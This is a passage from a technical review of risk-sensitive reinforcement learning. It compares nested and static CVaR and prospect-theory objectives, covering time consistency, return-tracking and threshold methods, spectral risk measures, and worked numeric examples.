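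These systems may still behave well, but they lack the guarantee their designers relied on. One can check a policy by estimating its true CVaR from simulated returns. The best possible CVaR lies between this estimate and the recursion's value, so if the two agree, the policy is optimal. In the three-action problem they are 0 and 100, a gap that is a sign something may be wrong.

### Attempts at a repair

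Godbout and Durand have not found a general correction. In the 2026 version of their paper, they still think the method is worth repairing for a single starting level, because a bounded variable is easier to divide into a grid. They leave open whether every history-dependent policy has an equivalent risk-level policy without a gap. If so, an algorithm might find the correct value by taking the lowest value the recursion gives to any equivalent policy, since the recursion never underestimates a policy's value. They also don't know how to detect a gap without first computing the worst-case reweighting of whole histories, which the recursion was meant to avoid.

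Other researchers have gone back to tracking the return. Muni and colleagues cite the failure of the risk-level method and improve the threshold recursion instead. Ni and Lai also track the distance to a threshold in their 2026 work on CVaR. A later section describes one setting where a similar exchange is valid, but return tracking remains the reliable method for static CVaR in an ordinary MDP.

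## What do nested objectives give up?

Return tracking keeps the static objective but enlarges the state. The other repair is to replace the objective with a nested one, for which a Bellman recursion holds by definition on the original state. The agent then has no reason to abandon its plan, but the plan may score badly on the designer's original objective. *Risk-averse formulations of Stochastic Optimal Control and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the extension of risk aversion to sequential problems as still somewhat controversial.

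### A recursion by construction

Ruszczyński published the standard version for MDPs in 2010. One chooses a one-step score σ, sets the value at the end of the process to 0, and works backwards with

V(s) = the maximum over actions of σ[reward + V(next state)],

where σ uses the transition probabilities for the current state and action. If σ is the mean, this is the ordinary Bellman recursion. Other choices of σ also work if they meet three conditions:

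- Monotonicity: a prospect that pays at least as much as another in every case scores at least as high.
- Cash additivity: adding a sure amount to a prospect raises its score by that amount.
- Normalisation: a prospect that pays nothing scores 0.

*Risk-Averse Optimal Path Problems for Markov Models* (Ruszczyński and Çavuş, 2011) includes monotonicity in its definition of a risk measure at each date. Monotonicity means that raising the value of one next state can never lower the current score, so the agent can settle its later choices first. Under cash additivity, past rewards add the same amount to every option's score, so they don't affect the choice. Beiglböck and colleagues prove that these two conditions together also imply locality, which means that after tails, the score depends only on what can still happen and not on the rewards heads would have brought.

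Cash additivity also helps when there is no deadline. With a discount factor γ below 1, it makes each update reduce any error in the values to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated updates converge.

CVaR at a fixed level meets all the conditions. In the two-stage example with α = 0.5, another toss after tails has a CVaR of 0, so an agent using nested CVaR takes the sure 4. At the start, it therefore faces an even chance of 10 or 4, which has a CVaR of 4. Its plan and its later choice agree, but tossing again after tails would have given a static CVaR of 5.

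### How caution compounds

Nested objectives give up much more over many steps. Suppose an agent must make 100 fair bets of 1, and α = 0.5. The worst half of each bet is a loss, so nested CVaR subtracts 1 at every step and ends at −100. Static CVaR averages the worst half of the totals, where wins and losses largely cancel, and comes to about −7.96. The nested score equals the total from losing all 100 bets, an outcome with a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

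A nested objective can also lead an agent to reject favourable bets. If each bet wins with probability 0.7, the 100 bets earn 40 on average, and the worst half of the possible totals averages about 33. But a single bet has a CVaR of −0.2, so the nested score for all 100 is −20, and the agent would pay to avoid them.

A designer could try to compensate by raising α. At a level of about 0.926, nested CVaR gives the 100 fair bets a score of −7.96, the same as static CVaR at 0.5. But with 10,000 bets, it gives −796, while static CVaR at 0.5 gives about −80. The nested score grows in proportion to the number of bets and the static score only with its square root, so a given α matches the static score for only one number of bets.

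Gagne and Dayan show that the number of stages can even change the direction of the effect. In their example, each stage pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 otherwise. At α = 0.1, one stage has a CVaR of −1. Four stages have a nested score of −4 but a static CVaR of about 0.88, because even an unlucky run rarely contains more than two losses. They suggest that some extreme caution in people could come from viewing a problem as a long series of steps and judging each one pessimistically. If so, encouraging people to consider the whole range of final results should make them less cautious.

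Under nested CVaR, a remote disaster can have the same effect as a likely one. Gagne and Dayan extend their earlier example, in which the agent receives 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise faces a further choice. They add a chain of unlikely events after that choice, ending in a loss of 5, and let the agent take a sure loss of 4 at the start instead. The loss of 5 has a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so it hardly affects static CVaR at α = 0.1. But each event in the chain has a probability of 0.1, equal to α, so the nested recursion uses only the worst branch at each step and carries the −5 back unchanged to the start. The agent therefore takes the sure loss of 4.

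### When nesting is less cautious

Nested CVaR can also be higher than static CVaR, so it isn't a safe lower bound. In another of Gagne and Dayan's examples, the agent receives a single reward of 1 if it survives a number of steps, each of which ends the process with probability 0.05. At α = 0.1, the scores are as follows.

| Steps to survive | Expected return | Nested CVaR | Static CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
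| 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.125 | 0 |

Over three steps, more than a tenth of all runs fail, so the worst tenth consists entirely of failures and static CVaR is 0. The nested score applies CVaR at each step instead of to whole runs. Half of the worst tenth at each step is failure and the other half is survival, so each step halves the value, which stays above 0. When the payoffs of successive bets add up, gains can offset losses, and nesting ignores this. That offsetting can't happen here because one failure ends the run.

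Gagne and Dayan point out that the nested agent behaves as if the chance of failure at each step were 50% instead of 5%. In general, if the true chance is h and α is larger than h, the agent acts as if the chance were h/α. This is the same as discounting at a constant rate, the only kind of discounting that Strotz found to be consistent.

### Committed, naive and nested agents on one map

Gagne and Dayan compared three kinds of CVaR agent on a small map. An agent starts in the top left corner and can leave on the right for a reward of 3 or on the left for a loss of 2. Any move may push it down a row, and falling off the bottom brings a loss of 15. Moving right is twice as likely to push it down as moving left.

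At α = 0.18, the committed agent heads for the goal from every square, even in the bottom row. An agent that started in the bottom row with the same α would try to quit, but the committed agent counts landing there as part of the bad luck it accepted at the start. The naive agent also sets out for the goal but turns back if it slips down a row. The nested agent quits immediately. At much higher or lower values of α, the three behave more alike.

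As in Gagne and Dayan's other simulation, the committed policy may not be exactly optimal. They also could not tell from their data which agent people resemble, because all three versions fit the choices in their two-stage learning task equally well.

### The same distribution, a different score

Nested scores depend on when information arrives as well as on the distribution of the return. In the earlier example with two coin tosses and a payment of 1 for each head, nested CVaR at α = 0.5 was 0. If someone tosses both coins behind a screen and reveals only the total, the possible payments and their probabilities stay the same, but there is only one step and the score is 0.5.

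Beiglböck and colleagues compare two cases that differ only in whether the single random draw that determines a prize takes place in the first period or the second. A static score is the same in both cases. A nested score can differ between them, although nested CVaR with the same level in both periods does not. The value of this nested CVaR depends on how many stages the information arrives in, so a programmer who models each decision as two short steps instead of one may unintentionally change the agent's objective.

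This dependence is the price of consistency for almost every score. Kupper and Schachermayer proved that a family of scores with the three properties above can be time consistent and depend only on the distribution of the final payoff X if and only if it has the entropic form

(1/k) log E[exp(kX)],

or is one of two limiting cases. As k approaches 0, the score becomes the expected return. As k falls towards minus infinity, it becomes the worst case. At later dates, the same formula applies with the probabilities that then hold.

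The theorem has two further assumptions. The first is relevance: any possible loss, however unlikely, must lower the score of an otherwise riskless prospect. This excludes the best-case score, which ignores any loss that isn't certain. The second is that there is a fresh continuous random draw in every period. Kupper and Schachermayer don't assume that the agent dislikes risk, so k can be positive. Without cash additivity, their result allows the wider class of certainty equivalents described earlier.

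An entropic agent with k = −0.1 is consistent without nesting. When it plans in the two-stage example, it scores taking the 4 at 6.56 and tossing again at 6.43. After tails, it scores the sure payment at 4 and the toss at 3.80, so it keeps to its plan. It also gives 100 fair bets a total score of −4.99 whether it judges them together or one at a time, because entropic scores add across independent prospects.

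CVaR is coherent, meaning that it is monotone and cash additive, rewards diversification, and doubles when the stakes double. Among entropic scores, only the expected return and the worst case have the last two properties. *Time consistency of dynamic risk measures* likewise reports that, on finite trees of events, nesting coherent scores that depend only on distributions gives another such score only in these two cases. CVaR equals the expected return at α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α approaches 0. At every level in between, the designer must choose between a score that depends only on the return's distribution and one that is time consistent.

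### Nested CPT

A nested objective can also use the CPT value as its one-step score. In the two-stage example with a linear value function and δ = 0.65, this is the recursion from earlier, which assigns 4.39 to another toss after tails and 6.85 to the whole game. The agent tosses again after tails because 4.39 exceeds the 4 it could take. That policy has a static CPT value of 5.99, while taking the 4 would have given 6.63.

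Nested CVaR was too pessimistic to find the plan worth 5. Nested CPT therefore errs in the opposite direction, because it values the game above what any plan is worth under static CPT. The nested agent would turn down a sure 6.7 to play the game, although no plan is worth that much. A precommitted or naive agent would take the 6.7.

A sophisticated agent would take it too. Like the nested agent, it works backwards and tosses after tails, so the two are easy to confuse. But the sophisticated agent passes back only the action it will take, then scores the resulting distribution of total returns from the start, which gives 5.99. The nested agent passes back the number 4.39 and treats it as a sure payment. The sophisticated agent keeps the static objective and accepts that its later selves will apply that objective from their own positions, while the nested agent has a different objective that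 all its selves share.

Nested CPT also distorts sure amounts when the value function is curved. The CPT value isn't an amount of money, so if the next step treats it as one, the agent applies the value function again. At a = 0.88 and λ = 2.25, three applications reduce a certain gain of 100 to about 23 and turn a certain loss of 100 into about −198, even without risk or discounting. A designer can avoid this by converting each score back into the sure amount with the same CPT value before passing it on. This preserves sure amounts but doesn't restore cash additivity, which loss aversion and curvature each break.

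### Learning nested CPT values

*Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Measures* (2018) notes that dynamic programming equations exist for CPT-based objectives both with and without a deadline. If the objective is built up step by step, this is consistent with the earlier result that static CPT has no Bellman recursion. Lin and Marcus took this approach in 2013 and 2018, optimising the sum of each period's CPT value in systems with known transition probabilities.

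Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*, extended the idea to agents that must learn by acting. They write the value of taking action a in state s, and following policy π afterwards, as

Q(s, a) = CPT[reward + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × Σ π(a′ | s′) × Q(s′, a′)].

Their paper uses costs, but the structure is the same for rewards. Taken literally, this formula averages over the next states with ordinary probabilities and distorts only the probabilities of the immediate reward. The paper's sampling procedure instead tries the action many times, adds the value of each next state to the reward, sorts the totals and gives them CPT decision weights, so it distorts the probabilities of the next states as well. Only the sampling procedure produces the 6.85 in the two-stage example.

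The convergence proof requires bounded costs, a discount factor below 1, and a weighting function with a bounded slope. The value function must be invertible and differentiable, and its slope must never increase. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, with learning rates that shrink neither too fast nor too slowly. Ramasubramanian and colleagues conclude that the estimates then converge to a unique solution with probability 1. They remark that the key step, showing that each update shrinks errors, would be immediate if CPT were cash additive.

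Without cash additivity, these conditions aren't enough. With a linear value function, λ = 2.25, a discount factor of 0.9, and a certain loss of 1 at every step, each update multiplies the previous estimate by 2.25 × 0.9, or about 2.03, before adding the new loss, so the estimates grow without limit. The discount factor would have to be below 0.44 to prevent this. A proof needs a limit on how steep the value function can be, and ordinary loss aversion may exceed it. Ramasubramanian and colleagues avoid the problem in their experiments by leaving out loss aversion, but they use Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function, which violates their condition on slopes.

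They tested two learning algorithms on grids where an agent must reach a goal and avoid obstacles. An ordinary cell costs 1, and in the larger grid the four obstacles cost 10, 20, 30 and 40. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9. The table shows the average number of visits to each obstacle over 100 runs.

| Cost of the obstacle | CPT-SARSA | CPT-Actor-Critic | Q-learning on expected cost |
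|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.87 | 29.82 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 2.81 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 1.42 | 4.55 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ramasubramanian and colleagues interpret the difference as human-like caution, but they didn't compare the agents with any people. The comparison with Q-learning is also doubtful, because incomplete training probably explains much of the gap. With a discount factor of 0.9, wandering among ordinary cells forever has a total cost of 10, the same as one visit to the lowest-cost obstacle. An agent that had learned to minimise expected cost would not enter that obstacle 30 times in a run.

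### Does skewness survive nesting?

The CPT agent enters Barberis's casino because a series of even bets, with the right exit plan, gives a small chance of a large gain. Nesting removes most of this attraction. With δ = 0.65, static CPT gives five straight wins a weight of about three times their probability, while nested CPT gives them about half their probability.

A loss-averse agent that judges every round from its current wealth never enters the casino. With no rounds left, the game is worth 0. With one round left, the bet is worth less than 0 to the agent, so it declines and the game is still worth 0. The same argument applies at every earlier round.

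A nested objective can also depend on the past. In *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Haskell (2026) derives a recursive form for history-dependent preferences from axioms that include dynamic consistency, and identifies the smallest summary of the agent's history that a recursion has to track. In the casino, the natural summary is the agent's winnings. The agent can then keep its reference point at the wealth it arrived with, apply the value function only when it leaves, and apply probability weights at each round.

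This agent does enter a long casino, but its plan is the reverse of Barberis's loss-exit plan. With a linear value function, λ = 2.25 and δ = 0.65, the shortest casino it enters has 20 rounds. It plans to leave if it wins the first bet and, if it loses, to play until it is back to even or the casino closes.

| Plan for 20 rounds | Static CPT value | Nested CPT value |
|---|---|---|
| Leave after a first loss, play on after a first win | 0.23 | −0.80 |
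| Leave after a first win, play on after a first loss | −2.30 | 0.01 |

The two objectives rank the plans in opposite orders. When the agent is behind, each further loss has a probability of 0.5 but gets a weight of only 0.439. Repeated over many rounds, this weighting greatly overstates the chance of returning to even and gives almost no weight to the rare large loss, which static CPT overweights. The nested agent is consistent only because it plans from the start to behave as Barberis's naive agent ends up behaving.

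A nested CPT agent still values skewness if it comes in a single step. Consider a ticket that wins 31 with probability 1/32 and loses 1 otherwise. With the same preferences, the ticket is worth 0.93 if one draw decides it. If five coin tosses are revealed one at a time and the ticket wins only if all five are heads, its nested value is −1.29. The agent would therefore buy lottery tickets and bet on single numbers at roulette, but would reject the same odds when they build up over a series of even bets.

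## Can the repairs for CVaR be carried over to CPT?

The repairs for CVaR carry over to CPT only in part. A nested objective can use CPT's weights, but in a casino it leads to roughly the reverse of the plan that static CPT recommends. Return tracking keeps the static objective, so it is the more promising repair to extend. For both CVaR and CPT, an optimal policy, if one exists, need depend only on the state, the time and the accumulated return. To find that policy for CVaR, the agent can fix a threshold b and maximise an ordinary expected utility, which a Bellman recursion can solve, but fixing a single number does not simplify the CPT problem in this way.

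General conditions for dynamic programming don't explain the difference, because CVaR fails them too. Ávila Pires and colleagues require the indifference to mixtures discussed earlier and, with discounting, that multiplying all returns by the discount factor never reverses a ranking. Without a deadline, their guarantees also require the score to be Lipschitz, which means that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the distribution. They prove that any Lipschitz score that is indifferent to mixtures is an expected utility. CVaR is Lipschitz but not an expected utility, so it cannot be indifferent to mixtures. Their method can therefore optimise CVaR only through the threshold formula.

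With a deadline, they found a score that passes without being an expected utility. It is 1 if the return is certain not to be negative and 0 otherwise. CPT is not such an exception, so the question is whether an outer search can turn it into an expected utility, as it can for CVaR.

### Many tail levels instead of one

Spectral risk measures are a step from CVaR towards CPT. Each is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. Unlike CVaR, a spectral measure can use all the outcomes, but it never gives a better outcome more weight than an equally likely worse one. In CPT's terms, it has a convex weighting function w, which gets steeper towards the worst outcomes.

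If the average contains only two CVaR levels, the agent needs two thresholds, and the utility function it maximises has two kinks. With a continuous range of levels, the thresholds merge into a whole function. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes*, extended the threshold method to this case. Converted from costs to rewards, their formula is

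score of X = the maximum over h of { E[h(X)] − penalty(h) },

where h can be any increasing concave utility function. The penalty depends on h and on the measure's weights, but not on the policy. For CVaR, it is enough to consider functions of the form h(x) = b − max(b − x, 0)/α, which have no penalty.

The agent can choose h before the policy, as it does with b. For each h, it finds the best policy by return tracking, then compares the results. Bäuerle and Glauner proved that a best h and a best policy exist under suitable continuity conditions, with or without a deadline. Their method also allows a curved value function, as long as the probability weights remain spectral. With discounting, the agent generally has to track the discount factor as well as the accumulated return. This is unnecessary for CVaR because its utility functions are simpler.

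The outer search is much harder than the search for b. Bäuerle and Glauner approximate the function by straight segments between m evenly spaced points. The error is at most 2/(m − 1) times the largest weight times the largest possible total cost. Suppose the largest weight is 20, as for CVaR at α = 0.05, and total costs lie between 0 and 1. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 then requires 4,001 points, so the search has 4,001 dimensions, and the agent must solve an MDP to test each candidate. The problem is also not convex, so Bäuerle and Glauner suggest a global search method such as simulated annealing, which makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a local optimum.

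### Overweighting the best outcomes

CPT's weighting function has an inverse-S shape. Near certainty it is convex, as in a spectral measure, but near impossibility it is concave, so it overweights the best outcomes as well as the worst. The average of the best fraction β of outcomes isolates this second feature. It has its own threshold formula:

upper-tail average = the minimum over c of { c + E[max(X − c, 0)] / β }.

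CVaR is a maximum over its threshold, while the upper-tail average is a minimum. Suppose the agent tosses a coin to choose between two policies. At any fixed threshold, the expression in braces for this mixture is the average of its values for the two policies. The maximum of an average is never higher than the average of the two maxima, so CVaR is convex in the return distribution. The mixture therefore can't score higher than the better policy, and a deterministic policy is enough. The upper-tail average is concave in the distribution, because the minimum of an average is never lower than the average of the two minima, so a mixture can score higher than either policy.

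For example, an agent chooses between a sure 4 and a 1/4 chance of 10, and it scores each option by the average of the best half of its outcomes. The sure payment scores 4 and the gamble scores 5. If the agent gambles with probability 2/3, it gets 10 with probability 1/6 and 4 with probability 1/3. These outcomes make up the best half, and their average is 6.

Ávila Pires and colleagues call this score optimistic CVaR. They suggest it for problems such as scientific discovery, where an exceptional solution is very valuable and researchers can discard poor ones. Their method solves an expected-utility problem for each c and then minimises over c. In the example, it finds the correct value of 6 at c = 2. However, the sure payment and the gamble are equally good at that threshold, and a program that picks one of them scores only 4 or 5. Their argument for recovering a policy doesn't cover such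 ties, because it lets the policy change with c, whereas the agent must settle on one policy.

### A search over two thresholds

CPT combines the convex and concave cases. A simplified weighting function shows how far the threshold method can handle both. The method below is a derivation from the two threshold formulas, not a published algorithm. Let the score be

S(X) = 0.6 × mean + 0.25 × average of the worst quarter + 0.15 × average of the best quarter.

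This corresponds to a weighting function made of three straight lines, with w(1/4) = 0.30, w(1/2) = 0.45 and w(3/4) = 0.60. Tversky and Kahneman's function at δ = 0.65 gives 0.293, 0.439 and 0.599. The simplified score produces the same reversal in the two-stage example. At the start, planning to take the 4 after tails scores 6.7 and planning to toss again scores 6.0. After tails, taking the 4 scores 4 and tossing again scores 4.5.

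Substituting the threshold formulas gives, for any policy,

S(X) = the maximum over b of the minimum over c of { 0.25b + 0.15c + E[f(X)] },

where f(x) = 0.6x − max(b − x, 0) + 0.6 max(x − c, 0).

If b is below c, the utility function f has a slope of 1.6 below b, 0.6 between b and c, and 1.2 above c. The agent is therefore cautious about gambles around b and attracted to gambles around c.

The agent wants the policy with the highest S. It can again choose b before the policy, but choosing c first swaps a minimum with a maximum, the step that invalidated the risk-level recursion. Here the swap is valid if the agent may randomise. Randomised policies form a convex set, because choosing between two of them at random gives another. For a fixed b, the expression in braces is linear in the return distribution and convex in c, and c only has to range over the possible returns, so both orders give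 the same value by a standard minimax theorem.

The best score is therefore

the maximum over b of the minimum over c of { 0.25b + 0.15c + the maximum over policies of E[f(X)] }.

Return tracking solves the innermost problem. One backward computation covers all pairs of thresholds with the same gap c − b, because moving both thresholds together changes only the agent's starting distance from them. An engineer can also use ordinary reinforcement learning by giving the agent the change in f as its reward after each step. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that only expected utilities can be converted into rewards this way, so CVaR and CPT both need the outer search first.

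In the two-stage example, c = 10 is the best choice at every b. The scores are then 6.0 at b = 0, 6.7 at b = 4 and 6.0 at b = 10, so the method correctly selects taking the 4. As with CVaR, the score is flat over part of the range, here at 6.0 from b = 0 to b = 1.2, and a simple search could get stuck there.

In other problems, the agent has to randomize. Suppose it chooses between a sure 4, which has a value of 4, and a 10% chance of 34, which has a value of 4.08. The search ends at b = 0 and c = 4/3 with a value of 4.2, which neither action achieves alone. At these thresholds the two actions have the same expected utility, so any mixture of them solves the innermost problem. The agent achieves 4.2 by gambling with probability 5/6, which puts exactly a quarter of outcomes above c.

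The same choice shows how the convex and concave parts interact. As the probability of gambling rises from 0, the score falls from 4 to 3.4 because zeros fill the worst quarter. It then climbs to 4.2 as the chance of 34 improves the best quarter, and drops to 4.08 when the agent always gambles.

### From two thresholds to the full weighting function

A smooth weighting function requires a continuous range of tail levels instead of two quarters. One can split an inverse-S function into convex and concave parts. The threshold b then becomes a concave function h, as in Bäuerle and Glauner's method, and c becomes a convex function k. To include CPT's value function, one applies h and k to v(x) instead of x. If the weighting functions for gains and losses differ, each needs its own split. The agent maximises over h, minimises over k, and solves an expected-utility problem with utility function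 h + k.

Both outer searches are now over functions, so they have infinitely many dimensions. The search over k remains convex, so it is manageable even when approximated in many dimensions. The search over h is not concave and may have many local optima. A fine grid solves this problem for a single threshold, but the grid quickly becomes too large as thresholds are added. With five lower-tail levels and 100 candidate values for each threshold, there are about 92 million ordered combinations, and each requires its own minimisation over k.

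Tversky and Kahneman's probability weighting function is infinitely steep at 0 and 1, so the largest weight in Bäuerle and Glauner's error bound is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

If only finitely many returns are possible, h and k reduce to lists with one number per return. This is true of the casino with a deadline, but Hu and colleagues could optimise directly over the distribution of winnings in that case, which is simpler.

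### A test that every optimum passes

Machina found a weaker link between these scores and expected utility in 1982. If a score changes smoothly with the distribution, it ranks small changes to any given distribution in the same way as an expected utility does. Machina called the corresponding utility function the local utility. For a CPT agent, its slope at a gain x is

v′(x) × w′(P(X > x)),

so an extra dollar counts for more where w is steep. This makes the local utility the same function as the credit φ in Lepel and Barakat's policy gradient. For a spectral measure, it is the function h that achieves the maximum for the current policy.

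The best policy must also maximise the expected value of its own local utility. If another policy had a higher expected value under that utility, mixing in a little of it would raise the original score. Return tracking can therefore test any candidate policy. One computes the policy's return distribution, derives the local utility from it, and checks whether a Bellman recursion finds a policy with a higher expected local utility.

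Passing this test doesn't make a policy optimal. In the two-stage example with δ = 0.65, three policies pass.

| Probability of tossing again after tails | CPT value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.63 |
| About 0.65 | 5.92 |
| 1 | 5.99 |

If the agent always tosses, for example, its local utility is 3.08 for the sure 4 and averages 3.85 for a toss. Because tossing scores higher, gradient training can end at the worse plan.

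An agent could also try to find the best policy by repeatedly switching to whichever one is best for its current local utility, but it may never settle on one. In the earlier choice between a sure 4 and a 1/4 chance of 10, scored by the best half of outcomes, an agent that takes the 4 has a local utility that counts only returns above 4, so it switches to the gamble. Its new local utility counts every unit up to 10 equally, so it switches back. It alternates forever between scores of 4 and 5 and never finds the mixture that scores 6.

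CVaR is easier to repair because its local utilities all have the same shape and differ only in b. A CPT agent's local utility depends on the whole return distribution, so there is no comparably short list of local utilities to try.

### Weights that change during the game

Another way to restore a recursion is to let the weighting function vary from date to date. According to *Time consistency of dynamic risk measures and dynamic performance measures* (2023), a risk measure that applies the same weighting function at every date is strongly time consistent only if the function leaves probabilities unchanged, although it can satisfy weaker forms of time consistency.

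Ma, Wong and Zhang (2018), in *Time-Consistent Conditional Expectation Under Probability Distortion*, keep the original weights at the start and choose the later ones so that the tower property holds. For two fair coin tosses, the weight of winning the second toss becomes

- w(1/4) / w(1/2) after a win, and
- (w(3/4) − w(1/2)) / (1 − w(1/2)) after a loss.

With δ = 0.65, these weights are 0.668 and 0.286. Two wins in a row then have a weight of 0.439 × 0.668 = 0.293, which is exactly w(1/4). In the two-stage example, another toss after tails is now worth 2.86 instead of 4.39, so the agent takes the 4 as planned.

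The construction requires a fixed ranking of outcomes. Ma and colleagues assume that the payoff rises with the final position of a single process, either a tree whose branches rejoin or a one-dimensional diffusion. If the payoff falls with the final position, the two weights swap places, so no single set of weights covers both cases. If branches cross, so that some results after a loss are better than some after a win, generally no suitable weighting function exists. Their model also contains no decisions, and they present it as a first step towards optimisation.

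They also report a result on investment by He, Strub and Zariphopoulou. If the weights may change with time but not with the state, a consistent weighting function must come from a family introduced by Wang, unless the agent avoids risky assets. Each function in this family bends in only one direction, so CPT's inverse-S function is not among them.

Decisions are a problem because they can change how outcomes rank. Suppose heads pays 5 in the two-stage example. Taking the 4 after tails makes tails the worse branch, but tossing again leads to one result above 5 and one below it. One can still calculate the weight that reproduces the static CPT value of tossing again, but that weight depends on how much heads pays.

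| Payment for heads | Weight of winning the second toss | Value of tossing again after tails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.286 | 2.86 |
| 5 | 0.404 | 4.04 |
| 0 | 0.668 | 6.68 |

Comparing these values with the sure 4 gives the best initial plan in every row. But the agent can choose the right weight only if it knows what heads would have paid, the same information Machina's agent has to keep.

What the best static CPT plan prescribes after tails depends on what heads would have paid. A better memory of past events cannot replace that information, because the summary of the past in Haskell's recursion covers only what the agent has experienced. The axiom of dynamic consistency also prevents the agent's ranking of its options after tails from depending on what heads would have paid.
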